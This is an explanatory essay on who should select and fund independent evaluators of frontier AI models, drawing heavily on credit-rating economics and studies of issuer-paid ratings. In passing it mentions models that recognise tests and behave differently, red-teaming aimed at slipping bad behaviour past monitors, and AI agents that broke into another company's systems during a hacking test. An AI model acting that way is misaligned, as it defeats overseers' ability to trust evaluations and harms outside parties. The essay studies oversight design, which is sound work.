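# Who should pay for and choose the independent evaluators of AI systems

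## What AI evaluators do, and who can choose and pay them

AI evaluators are outside organizations that test AI systems or assess the safety practices of the developers that build them. The best-known evaluators, such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) and Transluce, are small and mostly nonprofit, though large consulting firms such as Accenture have begun to do the same work. The developers they evaluate are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few others.

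A developer usually decides which evaluators can examine its AI systems, and it often supplies the money, computing power or access they need. Bond issuers have long chosen and paid the agencies that rate their bonds, and companies have long done the same with the accountants who audit their books. In each case, the party being evaluated can choose a different evaluator next time. People disagree about whether AI developers should keep this role and, if not, who should choose and pay the evaluators.

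### What evaluators produce

A capability test measures what a model can do, usually shortly before its release. The evaluator gives the model questions or whole scenarios in a field where skill is dangerous, such as hacking or biology, and analyses the responses. If the model does well, the developer has reason to add protections, such as making it refuse certain requests from the general public. SecureBio, a nonprofit specializing in biology, tested OpenAI's Astra model before its release. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, OpenAI agreed to five business days of evaluation, but SecureBio got four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

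Evaluators test a safeguard mostly by attacking it, which they call red-teaming. They try to get a model to misbehave, or to get bad behaviour past the systems that should catch it. Buck, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, gives the example of David Rein, who red-teamed the monitors at Anthropic.

Developers also write risk reports giving their own account of the dangers their models pose and why they think those dangers are under control. An outside reviewer can assess where the argument holds. When METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot risk report in 2025, Anthropic shared internal documents, answered questions in writing and let METR interview key employees. For a later review, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR also had a version of the report with five passages omitted from the public version, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

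Evaluators also carry out audits in the strict sense, which check conduct against a stated standard. Large developers publish safety frameworks, which describe the tests and protections they will apply as their models become more capable. The auditor checks whether the company did what it wrote. Most audits of this kind have yet to happen. Illinois will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits from January 2028 and to publish summaries, as MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports.

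Buck distinguishes the evaluations on this list that generate new facts (capability tests and red-teaming) from those that analyse evidence (reviews of risk reports and most compliance audits). The company under review supplies most of that evidence, and the evaluator often cannot repeat it in public, so the published finding amounts to "based on private facts, things look ok". Buck calls this "evidence-laundering" but doesn't mean it as a criticism, because it lets a company inform the public without revealing its secrets. Readers of such a report cannot check the reasoning against the facts and have to rely on the reviewer's competence and freedom to speak. Who chose the reviewer therefore matters more here than it does for a test that another laboratory could repeat.

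An embedded evaluator may do any of these jobs from inside the company. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators with access comparable to an employee's, who can watch a model develop during training, follow decisions about its release and talk to staff.

### Why anyone wants outsiders

Developers know far more about their models than anyone else, and they cannot publish all of it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety-relevant information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details about computing power and training. The company says it wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. Outsiders can also bring skills the company lacks and think of tests its staff have missed.

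The other reason is that developers have an interest in the result. A favourable finding lets a developer release a product on schedule and reassure its customers and regulators, while an unfavourable one may delay the release. Yet developers do most of the testing themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study of the reports that companies issue with new models, traced 519 evaluations and found that 68% were internal.

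An outsider is supposed to have no such stake in the result, but it can acquire one. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports a remark by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who worked on two laws about AI auditors. She said evaluators tell her they are careful around developers because they hope to be "let back in" for the next job. Her account is second-hand, and she names nobody, but METR has made a similar admission about itself in print. Although it takes no fees from developers, it disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of computing power "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies", as NPR reports.

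### Five decisions inside the word "independent"

Nearly everyone in this debate wants evaluators to be independent, and the word runs together at least five decisions:

- who chooses the evaluator
- who pays, and how the fee is set
- who controls access and publication
- who checks the evaluator's work
- who bears the cost of a wrong finding

In September 2026 more than 100 AI researchers signed a letter setting out minimum conditions for evaluator independence. As AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* summarizes it, no developer should own or govern an evaluator or have other significant business with it, and no reward should depend on the evaluator's findings. These conditions are sensible, but an evaluator could meet all of them and still depend on the developer for its appointment.

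A developer selects an organization to do the evaluation, may then approve the individual evaluators, and later decides whether to invite them back. For example, under OpenAI's agreement with Transluce, OpenAI must approve each member of the embedded team and can screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Most of the pressure on evaluators probably comes from the decision about inviting them back, because a harsh report could hurt their chances of returning even if nobody ever mentions it.

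Payment is a separate matter, and it need not be money. Transluce accepts no fee from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. When there is a fee, how it is set can matter as much as who pays it. A flat fee fixed in advance doesn't depend on what the evaluator finds, but if the two sides renegotiate the fee each year, the client can hire another evaluator instead.

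When the rated party (the bond issuer, audited company or AI developer being judged) both chooses and pays its rater, the arrangement is called issuer-pays, a term from the bond market. Under independent assignment, someone other than the rated party chooses the evaluator, whoever pays. A developer could therefore pay for an entire evaluation under independent assignment, while an evaluation funded by a charity would not qualify if the developer chose the evaluator.

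Even if a public board appointed an evaluator and a public fund paid it, the developer could still control what it saw by deciding which files it could open. In Transluce's pilot with OpenAI, Transluce can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions, and the agreement rules out publishing results on models that exist only inside the company. Transluce can still report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls rights of this sort "meta-transparency". They let readers learn that information is missing, but not what it is.

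Of these decisions, how to check the evaluator gets the least attention. The strongest check is a back-check, in which someone else repeats part of the work to see whether the first report was accurate. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators should share their results so that other evaluators can judge the quality, which is a weaker check. Disclosure under AEF-1 is weaker still, because readers learn how much time and access an evaluator had but not whether the finding was right.

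Back-checking an AI evaluation is harder than back-checking a measurement of factory smoke, because the underlying science is weak. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure results reveal much outside the settings of the test. Models are also getting better at recognizing tests, and may behave differently when they do. An honest evaluator can therefore clear a dangerous model. Its report might look just like one from an evaluator that went easy on a client, which makes leniency harder to detect.

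A wrong finding tends to harm people who had no part in the contract. Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) cites the case as a warning, since Enron's collapse wiped out thousands of jobs and pensions. The imbalance could be larger with AI, because a wrongly cleared model may harm anyone, while a false alarm loses the developer weeks of sales and the developer knows whom to blame. Unless a law, an insurer or damage to its reputation makes the evaluator answer for wrongly clearing a model, it will mainly have reason to avoid false alarms.

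### Ways to combine choice and payment

The five decisions allow a great many arrangements. These are the main ways to combine the first two.

| Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | A real example |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | The developer | Accenture's evaluation work at Anthropic |
| A regulator | The developer | "Skilled person" reviews for which the UK's Financial Conduct Authority appoints the reviewer |
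| A board | A levy on all developers | Audits of English local councils through Public Sector Audit Appointments |
| The government, which does the work itself | The government | The evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| An insurer | The insurer | The German boiler association that became the first TÜV |

Some of the examples come from outside AI, where another kind of rated party takes the developer's place, and two of these fit only loosely. English councils pay set fees to the body that appoints their auditors, which is close to a levy (a compulsory charge that goes into a common fund) but not quite one. More than 20 entrepreneurs founded the boiler association as a joint venture after a fatal explosion in 1865, and it both inspected and insured boilers.

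The top row is issuer-pays and the other four are forms of independent assignment. In the second and third rows, the rated parties still provide the money, but no single company can withhold it from an evaluator whose report it dislikes. That protection may matter more than where the money comes from.

METR, which has no row in the table, is funded by donations, but developers still decide whether to let it in. This shows why changing only how evaluators are paid might disappoint. Siegel-Singh wants companies and governments to pool money for evaluators, and Anthropic would also like funding to come from "pooled or government sources" in the long term. A pool would free evaluators from having to please a particular funder, but it would not by itself stop a developer from admitting only the evaluators it finds comfortable.

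### Why the question became urgent in autumn 2026

In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) still described safety testing as dependent on developers' voluntary work with third parties. That month, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of the software company Hugging Face. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed independent evaluators in his company. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised "employee-like access", and by the end of the month six large technology companies had pledged in a White House accord to work with an outside auditor or evaluator.

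None of these promises settled who would pay. When Anthropic announced in September that it would pay Accenture directly, given the urgency of the work, it acknowledged that there was "no settled system for funding independent evaluation". CNBC (2026) reported in October that funding, access and lines of reporting were open questions. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators, but several researchers found the terms much narrower than Altman had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

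Funding for AI evaluation is growing. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of evaluation. METR announced commitments of around $71 million over six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024, and it still has fewer than 50 full-time staff. Organizations that grow this fast will come to depend on whatever arrangement is in place, which will make it harder for them to give up.

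There are serious arguments for leaving the choice with developers, at least for now. Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy nonprofit Fathom, estimates that the field consists of a few dozen organizations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise have probably crossed paths with the developers during their careers. A public board would have to draw on the same small pool of people, with the same conflicts of interest. Legal mandates also have drawbacks. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that organizations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy the law, and that assessors then struggle to win support inside the company for deeper changes.

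Freedman, however, fears that evaluators who depend on large developers for revenue will "start rubber-stamping stuff" to stay in favour. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, says that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms. Both describe an incentive, but neither proves that it made any particular AI evaluation too lenient. Most of the evidence on how much such an incentive distorts evaluations, and on whether having someone else choose or pay the evaluator reduces the distortion, comes from industries older than AI.

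## How choice and payment by the rated party distort a rating

People who fear that evaluators will start rubber-stamping assume that leniency is profitable. That depends on four quantities, which fit into a short inequality. The inequality is a simplification and is not taken from any of the economic models described below, though one of them contains a version of it.

### The honesty condition

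An evaluator that has found something bad can report it or go easy on the client. Going easy pays when

rV > qL

Here r is the added chance of losing the client after a harsh report, V is the value of that client's future business, q is the chance that someone discovers the leniency, and L is what the evaluator loses if that happens.

A large penalty for lenient ratings may not deter them if exposure is unlikely. In an illustrative case, an evaluator has a client worth $5 million in future work. A harsh report raises the chance of losing that client by 30 percentage points, an expected loss of $1.5 million. A lenient report carries a 5% risk of exposure, which would cost the evaluator $20 million, an expected loss of $1 million. The evaluator is therefore $500,000 better off on average with the lenient report, even though exposure would cost it four times what the client is worth.

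Each of the usual remedies works mainly on one of the four terms.

| Remedy | Term it changes | When leniency stops paying in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Someone other than the client chooses the next evaluator | r | below 20 percentage points |
| A ban on selling the client other services | V | below about $3.3 million |
| Back-checks of the evaluator's work | q | above 7.5% |
| Legal liability, or loss of a licence | L | above $30 million |

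The inequality has no term for the source of the money, so a levy leaves r and V unchanged as long as each developer still picks its own evaluator. Independent assignment lowers r directly, and could reduce it to zero if whoever assigns the work ignores developers' complaints about strict evaluators. A long contract that the client cannot cancel also lowers r, at least until renewal approaches.

V need not be a fee. For METR, it consists of access and free computing power. V can also be larger than one client's business, because there are only a few large developers, and if the others hear that an evaluator was hard on one of them, they may hesitate to give it access.

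The condition doesn't account for conscience, though many evaluators would report a danger whatever the consequences for themselves. It also leaves out honest mistakes and laziness. And it treats q as a known number, but in AI nobody knows how often leniency would be discovered.

### Shopping for the best opinion

A developer can also get a flattering result from evaluators who never slant their findings, by asking several of them for a report and publishing only the most favorable one.

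Suppose two unbiased evaluators each score the safety of the same model, and their errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The higher score equals the average of the two plus half the gap between them. The difference between the scores has a standard deviation of √2 × σ, so the average size of the gap is 2σ/√π, or about 1.13σ. Since the average of the two scores is unbiased, the higher score overstates the model's safety by half the gap, or about 0.56σ on average. The highest of three scores overstates it by about 0.85σ. If σ is 10 points on a hundred-point scale, a developer that reports only the highest score gains an average of nearly 6 points by asking two evaluators and more than 8 by asking three.

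Shopping for an evaluator matters even more when there is a pass mark. If a model's true score falls one standard deviation short of the mark, a single evaluator will wrongly pass it about 16% of the time. With three evaluators to choose from, the developer will find at least one that passes it about 40% of the time.

These figures are upper estimates in one respect, because they assume that evaluators' errors are independent, which is unlikely in practice. Kashyap and Kovrijnykh make this point about rating agencies, whose models and data have common features, in *Who Should Pay for Credit Ratings and How?* (2013). If two evaluators' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the bias from picking the better score falls from 0.56σ to 0.40σ.

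In 2009 the economists Skreta and Veldkamp used ratings shopping to explain why an upward bias in bond ratings appeared only in the years before the financial crisis, although issuers had been paying for ratings since the 1970s. They assume that every agency gives an unbiased forecast and that issuers can shop around, and they attribute the bias to the growing complexity of the assets. When an asset is simple, the agencies more or less agree, so an issuer gains little from a second opinion. As assets become harder to value, the forecasts spread out and the most favorable one gets further from the truth. In the calculation above, the bias is proportional to σ, so doubling the typical error doubles the bias even if the agencies remain just as honest. This is a bad sign for AI evaluation, where the methods are young and two competent teams might well disagree.

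Skreta and Veldkamp's result depends on investors who don't allow for ratings shopping. An investor who knew that an issuer had asked two agencies could discount the rating. Investors do this in a model by Francesco Sangiorgi and Chester Spatt, which Kashyap and Kovrijnykh summarize. Ratings in that model are still biased, but prices are not, because investors correct for the bias. Some waste remains because issuers buy too many ratings. Investors also cannot tell an issuer that asked once and got a high rating from one that asked twice and hid the low one, so they have to discount both.

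With AI, there may be no market price to correct for a distorted rating. A government official or a hospital that reads that a model passed an outside evaluation has to decide whether to rely on the result, and to do that would need to know how many evaluators the developer had approached. Requiring every result to be published would provide that information.

### Trusting investors and competing agencies

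The shopping calculation assumes honest raters, and the honesty condition assumes a single rater with a single client. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro 2010; published in the Journal of Finance in 2012) analyzes shopping and dishonesty together. It is probably the clearest account of how a rating can make a market worse than having no rating.

In their model, an investment is equally likely to be good or bad. A good one never defaults, and a bad one defaults with probability p. The rating agency receives a private signal about whether the investment is good or bad, and the signal is right with probability e, between a half and one. The agency sets its fee, shows the issuer its proposed rating, and is paid only if the issuer chooses to publish the rating. No issuer pays for a bad rating, so the agency earns nothing by giving one.

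Investors are either sophisticated, and understand the agency's conflict of interest, or trusting, and take ratings at face value. A trusting investor might be a pension fund manager whose pay depends very little on how the investments turn out, and who therefore has little reason to check the ratings.

If the agency receives a bad signal and publishes a good rating anyway, investors find out only if the investment defaults. After a bad signal the investment really is bad with probability e, and it then defaults with probability p, so the chance of exposure is e × p. Exposure costs the agency its future profits, which can be called R. The agency therefore inflates the rating whenever

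fee > e × p × R

This is the honesty condition with r set to one, because an agency that gives an unfavorable rating is certain to lose the fee. If signals are right 80% of the time and bad investments default half the time, a lie is exposed 40% of the time. The agency will then lie for a $1 million fee unless exposure would cost it more than $2.5 million.

The fee an agency can charge depends on how many investors take its ratings on trust. When an agency rates everything as good, sophisticated investors learn nothing from the rating and refuse to pay the high price. The issuer then sells only to the trusting investors, who buy more and pay a higher price than they would have without the rating. Without a rating, the issuer would sell less to each investor but could sell to all of them. It will pay the agency up to the difference between what it would earn with the rating and without it,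 and that difference grows with the number of trusting investors. Inflated ratings are a greater danger in booms, because more people take ratings on trust and fewer investments default. When the agency inflates every rating, the market as a whole does worse than it would without the agency.

Bolton and colleagues find that, over a broad range of conditions, two competing rating agencies produce a less efficient market than one. Competition does reduce what each agency can charge for an inflated rating, because a second good rating adds less to the sale price than the first. But each agency probably also has less future business to lose than a monopolist would, and the issuer can pick between two reports. In a two-period version of the model, which derives the cost of a lost reputation instead of assuming it, the monopoly is always more efficient.

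More evaluators would give the field capacity it badly needs. But as long as developers can choose among them and withhold results they dislike, AI evaluation may not improve as the number of evaluators grows, because developers will also have more chances to look for a favorable result.

Bolton and colleagues propose that issuers pay before they see the rating, that agencies be required to publish every rating they produce, and that someone oversee the agencies' methods. Payment in advance removes the reward for inflating a rating, but it leaves the issuer free to commission several ratings and publish the best, which is why they also call for mandatory publication. They add oversight because an agency that has already been paid may not invest in accuracy. These measures would not stop an issuer from guessing beforehand which agency will be generous and approaching only that one. An AI developer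 could do the same by privately running the tests that different evaluators have published.

Payment in advance may also achieve less in practice than in the model, because the client still decides who gets the next contract. Bolton and colleagues show separately that an agency is more likely to inflate ratings for an issuer that brings it large or repeated business, and a frontier AI developer is that kind of client.

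Two assumptions limit how well the model applies to AI evaluation. The first is that the accuracy of the agency's signal is fixed, so the agency can lie about its findings but cannot do careless research. The second is that when an investment defaults, investors learn for certain whether the agency lied, which Bolton and colleagues call "somewhat extreme". This second assumption is even less realistic for AI, because a dangerous capability may never cause visible harm, and if it does, outsiders may not be able to work out what the evaluator knew.

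### When reputation fails to keep raters honest

Rating agencies have always answered this kind of argument by saying that inflating ratings would be too risky, because their business rests on their reputation. *Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) tests that defence in a formal model. Bolton and colleagues mostly treat the cost of a lost reputation as a fixed number, whereas Mathis and colleagues let it depend on the agency's record, so an agency can build a reputation and later use it up by inflating ratings.

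They find that a rating agency may report accurately until investors trust it, and then use that trust to collect fees for inflated ratings. A long record of accurate reports is therefore weaker evidence about the next one than it seems. The agency's incentive to tell the truth also weakens as more of its business comes from rating complex products, because it has less other business to lose if its reputation suffers.

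Bar-Isaac and Shapiro argue in *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle* that the value of a rating agency's reputation changes with economic conditions, because it depends on fee income, how likely the rated securities are to default, expectations about the future and competition for analysts. Competition for staff also arises in AI, where evaluators and developers want to hire the same small group of people.

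This affects the choice between small specialist evaluators and large consulting firms. A specialist that only evaluates AI resembles the agency that depends on complex products. A firm like Accenture has a large business elsewhere, which a scandal over a dangerous AI model could damage. That risk should make it more careful, but only if its other customers would leave. Arthur Andersen had many other customers, and Bolton and colleagues cite its collapse after Enron as an example of severe punishment. They also point out that nothing similar happened to the rating agencies after 2008. A large consulting firm may also hope to sell other services to the developer it evaluates, which raises V.

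The model has only one rating agency, so it cannot show what happens when issuers shop around. Mathis and colleagues still advocated a "platform-pays" system, in which the issuer pays a central platform and the platform hires the agency.

### The case that the payer is not decisive

The problems described so far arise from what the rated party can do with its choice of rater. Kashyap and Kovrijnykh set shopping aside and ask how the rater's effort depends on who orders the rating. Their analysis makes the alternatives to having the rated party order it look less attractive.

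A firm needs money for a project, and nobody, including the firm, knows whether the project is good. A rating agency can find out more by working harder, but if it does no work, its signal is no better than a coin toss. Nobody can see how hard it works, so whoever orders the rating has to reward results. If the project looks promising beforehand, the best contract pays the agency only when it gives a high rating and the project succeeds. If the project looks poor beforehand, the best contract pays only for a low rating. Either way, the agency earns nothing when it gives a high rating and the project fails.

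Real agencies seldom work under such contracts, and Kashyap and Kovrijnykh treat these payments as a stand-in for reputation, since an agency with a good record can charge more later. Without some such reward, an agency paid a flat fee in advance would take the money and do nothing. This is a difficulty for AI evaluators, because a flat fee removes one reason to please the client but gives the evaluator no reason to look hard for problems.

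Raters work harder for larger rewards, so a rating's accuracy depends on how much the party ordering it will spend. A firm that could raise money without a rating won't spend much on one. In one numerical example, a good project returns $1.62 on average for every dollar invested and a bad one returns $0.54, so investors will fund an unrated project once they think it has more than about a 43% chance of being good. Below that point, the rating is equally accurate whether the firm, the investors or a public-spirited planner orders it. Above it, when all three would order one, the firm's rating is the least accurate and the planner's the most.

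An AI developer that may lawfully release a model without any outside evaluation is in much the same position as a firm that could raise money without a rating. It has some reason to want an evaluation, but it will forgo one that is too expensive, requires too much access or delays the release too long.

Investors get more accurate ratings than the firm does, but they order ratings even for projects so likely to be good that a rating is a waste of money. Competition leaves investors with no profit whether or not they order ratings, and they can pass the cost on to the firm through the interest rate. They also cannot all agree to stop, because if nobody else ordered ratings, one investor could profit by secretly buying a cheap one and lending only if it was high. For very promising projects, this waste outweighs the gain in accuracy, and the market does better when the firm orders the rating.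 For less certain projects above the 43% line, the market does better when investors order it.

Payment by investors also depends on keeping the rating from anyone who hasn't paid. If ratings leak, each investor waits for another to buy one, and nobody does. In Skreta and Veldkamp's model, payment by investors reduces the bias from shopping, but this problem may destroy the market for ratings. A secret report would be a poor solution for AI safety, because many of the people who most need to know that a model is dangerous would never buy the report.

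Kashyap and Kovrijnykh mainly compare who *orders* the rating, although their paper's title is about who should pay. The firm has no money of its own until the project succeeds, so investors advance the agency's fee even when the firm orders the rating. The versions of the model differ in whose interests determine whether to get a rating and how much to spend on it. When agencies compete for the firm's business, they cut their fees, which leads to less effort and worse ratings. A planner would order the most accurate rating available, so agencies could not win business by undercutting each other. The model therefore gives fairly strong support for changing who chooses, but much less for changing whose money funds the rating.

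Kashyap and Kovrijnykh also look at new kinds of security that are harder to rate. If everybody expects the extra difficulty, fees adjust, but the ratings are still less accurate. If the difficulty comes as a surprise and the agency is able to lie, its best strategy is to make no effort to evaluate projects and, when they look promising, to rate them all highly. The same problem could arise with AI, because each generation of models can turn out harder to test than the evaluator assumed when it agreed its terms.

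The model has large gaps. The agency's customer buys only one rating, which rules out shopping for a better one. The firm also knows no more about its project than anyone else does, which is plainly untrue of AI developers. Finally, the planner is idealized, since a real public board would face political pressure and a shortage of expertise.

According to Kashyap and Kovrijnykh, Harold Cole and Thomas Cooley argue that regulators' reliance on ratings probably distorted ratings more during the financial crisis than payment by issuers did. When the rules let banks or insurers hold only highly rated bonds, a high rating is valuable even if nobody believes it. A law that made a favourable audit a condition of selling an AI model could have the same effect. It would stop developers from going without an evaluation, but it would also make them more eager to find an evaluator who will approve their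 model.

The economists Konrad Stahl and Roland Strausz find that certification can be more transparent when sellers pay for it. A seller buys a certificate to prove that its product is good, so buyers can also learn from the absence of one, whereas a buyer pays for a certificate to settle its own doubts, which gives the certifier a reason to keep buyers doubtful. But Stahl and Strausz assume that the certifier is honest, so their result doesn't address the worry that a certifier will be lenient with the sellers who pay it. The result also depends on buyers noticing when a certificate is missing and holding that against the seller. Some customers of AI developers may do that, though they have less reason to when the danger is mostly to other people.

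## What credit ratings show about payment by issuers

Credit ratings are a good test of these models because some agencies have worked for both investors and issuers. A rating is a letter grade for the risk that a borrower will default, or fail to repay on time. The Standard & Poor's (S&P) scale runs from AAA, the safest, down to D for default. Ratings of BBB− and above count as investment grade.

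### How issuers came to pay

John Moody introduced the first securities ratings in April 1909 and sold them in a printed volume. No regulation required anyone to use them, but *The Value of Ratings* (Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt, 2024) finds that they moved bond yields. Moody's kept charging investors until 1970, when it began charging the companies whose bonds it rated. S&P did the same in July 1974. Investors now read most ratings for free.

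Rating agencies may have switched to charging issuers because subscribers could copy ratings and pass them on. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) cites the economist Lawrence White's observation that the switch coincided with the spread of cheap photocopying. Regulation may also explain the switch, because some investors are allowed to hold only investment-grade bonds, and an issuer without a good rating can't sell to them. Issuers may also have needed ratings because investors hesitate to lend to companies they know little about.

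These explanations are compatible. Copying would explain why agencies wanted to stop relying on subscribers, while regulation and nervous investors would explain why issuers agreed to pay. How much each contributed matters for reform. If copying was decisive, going back to payment by investors would be even harder now that anyone can share a rating online. If regulation was, governments could weaken issuers' demand for high ratings by using ratings less in their rules. The change coincided with photocopying, which suggests that copying played a part but doesn't show how large a part.

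### When S&P began charging issuers

For four years Moody's charged issuers while S&P still charged investors, which was close to an experiment. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while S&P charged investors, and rose to match Moody's after S&P began charging issuers.

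Jiang and colleagues studied bonds issued from 1971 to 1978. They estimated that S&P's ratings rose by an average of about 20% of a category, equivalent to moving one bond in five up one category. The increase lowered the interest rate on a bond by roughly 0.1 percentage points, which saved the issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars.

The evidence for the effect comes from the comparison with Moody's, which would also have raised its ratings if corporate bonds had become safer. The comparison does not rule out another change inside S&P in 1974, such as a new rating method, but S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or that had lower credit quality. A new method could have produced that pattern by chance, but this seems unlikely.

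S&P's ratings may have risen because it learned more about the companies it rated, and this explanation is harder to rule out. According to Becker and Milbourn, agencies consider a company's private information only when the company pays, so S&P may have heard reassuring facts from weaker companies once they became clients. Its earlier ratings may also have been too strict, in which case the higher ones were more accurate.

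Jiang and colleagues attribute the increase to a conflict of interest, and their study is probably the best evidence that the source of an agency's income affects its ratings. But when S&P switched, issuers began to pay and also gained bargaining power, because they could withhold payment. The study therefore can't show what would have happened if issuers had paid a compulsory levy instead.

### Agencies that investors still pay

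A few smaller agencies still charge investors, so economists can compare the two kinds of agency on recent bonds. *Estimating the Costs of Issuer-Paid Credit Ratings* (Cornaggia and Cornaggia, 2013) compares Moody's with Rapid Ratings, which charges subscribers. Moody's ratings were steadier but slower to reflect default risk. The lag remained after Cornaggia and Cornaggia adjusted for Moody's reluctance to change ratings often. Rapid Ratings also ranked borrowers by risk more accurately.

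One would expect an agency that wants to please issuers to downgrade them slowly, since a company benefits for as long as its rating stays too high. But with only one agency on each side of the comparison, any difference between the two in methods, data or staff could also explain the slow downgrades.

Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, compared three issuer-paid agencies with Egan-Jones, a small American agency that investors pay, and found that neither way of paying led to stricter or more accurate ratings. Among the issuer-paid agencies, S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict and no more accurate. Whether payment by issuers looks better or worse therefore depends on which agencies a study compares.

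The cases where two agencies' ratings diverge most are more informative. Günter Strobl and Han Xia studied these for S&P and Egan-Jones, in a paper whose abstract appears on Egan-Jones' page *Federal Reserve & Academic Studies*. Egan-Jones has an obvious interest in the findings. S&P was more likely to give a company the higher of the two ratings if the company had a lot of short-term debt or a new chief executive or finance chief, or if S&P had rated few of its bonds in the past. Strobl and Xia chose these features as signs that S&P's conflict of interest is severe. For example, a company with short-term debt must soon borrow again, and a company that has given S&P little business could give it more. A general difference in method would not obviously produce this pattern, though S&P might have had private information about these companies that justified a higher rating.

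### Two kinds of competitor

Payment by issuers may do more harm when agencies compete for the same clients. Fitch was a minor agency in corporate bonds until it expanded in the late 1990s. Its share of ratings in the median industry rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007. To study how Moody's and S&P responded, Becker and Milbourn compared industries where Fitch grew faster between 1995 and 2006 with those where it grew more slowly.

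Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings where Fitch's share was larger. An increase of about 14 percentage points in Fitch's share was associated with a one-step upgrade for roughly one company in five, or one in nine after controls for each company's finances. Ratings also became less informative. In one version of the analysis, companies that S&P rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade companies to default within three years when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high.

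Becker and Milbourn think these results arose because competition reduced the future profits that had made a good reputation worth protecting, which fits the prediction of Bolton and colleagues' model. Ratings shopping probably doesn't explain the results, because Moody's and S&P rate essentially all taxable corporate bonds sold publicly in the United States, even if the issuer refuses to pay. An issuer could add a Fitch rating but could not get rid of the other two.

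Another possibility is that Fitch grew fastest in industries where ratings were rising or becoming less accurate for some other reason. Becker and Milbourn tried to rule this out in several ways, including by predicting Fitch's later share of each industry from its share in 1995. But Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, controlled for unobserved differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings. Their result casts doubt on the claim that competition inflated ratings, but it bears less directly on the finding that ratings became worse at predicting default.

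Competition from Egan-Jones seems to have had the opposite effect. *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality* (Xia, 2014) compared S&P's ratings of each company before and after Egan-Jones began to cover it. The sample included 588 companies and about 12,000 observations from 1999 to 2011, according to a digest by the CFA Institute (2014), an association of investment professionals. After Egan-Jones began covering a company, S&P's ratings became three times as responsive to changes in the company's estimated risk of default, and share or bond prices reacted more strongly to S&P's downgrades.

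S&P seems to have responded only when Egan-Jones gave a company a lower rating than S&P had. If S&P had just been copying a rival with better information, it should have responded to higher ratings too. Xia concludes that S&P became more worried about its reputation.

The study measures the effect of a second rating from an agency that issuers don't pay. It does not measure the effect of changing who pays, because issuers kept paying S&P throughout. Egan-Jones raised the chance that someone discovers a lenient rating, which is q in the honesty condition. Fitch had much less reason to expose a lenient rating because it depended on the same issuers as S&P.

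Xia's result has other possible explanations. Egan-Jones decided when to begin covering each company, and it may have begun just as investors were becoming worried about that company. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Managerial Information Disclosure* reports that Egan-Jones's coverage also led managers to disclose more bad news voluntarily, so S&P may have had better information as well as a stronger motive. S&P may also have been improving anyway. *An Empirical Analysis of Changes in the Relative Timeliness* (Berwart, Guidolin and Milidonis, 2013) found that investor-paid agencies lost some of their lead over issuer-paid ones after American regulatory reforms between 2002 and 2006. But Egan-Jones began covering different companies at different times, so a general improvement is less likely to explain the whole effect.

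### Complex securities and clients who could leave

The worst failures involved collateralized debt obligations (CDOs). A CDO pools loans, bonds or other debts and sells claims on the pool in layers called tranches. Losses fall on the lowest tranche first, so the top one can be fairly safe even if the debts in the pool are risky. To decide how much of a CDO to rate AAA, an agency estimates a loss so large that the pool is very unlikely to exceed it. At Fitch, the chance of exceeding it over seven years had to be no more than 0.08%. If the estimated loss is 30% of the pool, the agency can rate the remaining 70% AAA.

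Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, obtained data on 916 CDOs from one of the three largest rating agencies. They compared the share of each CDO that the agency's model supported as AAA with the share the agency actually rated AAA. In a 2009 version of the paper, they report that 84% of the agency's adjustments to the model's AAA share were upward, and that the average adjustment added 12.1 percentage points.

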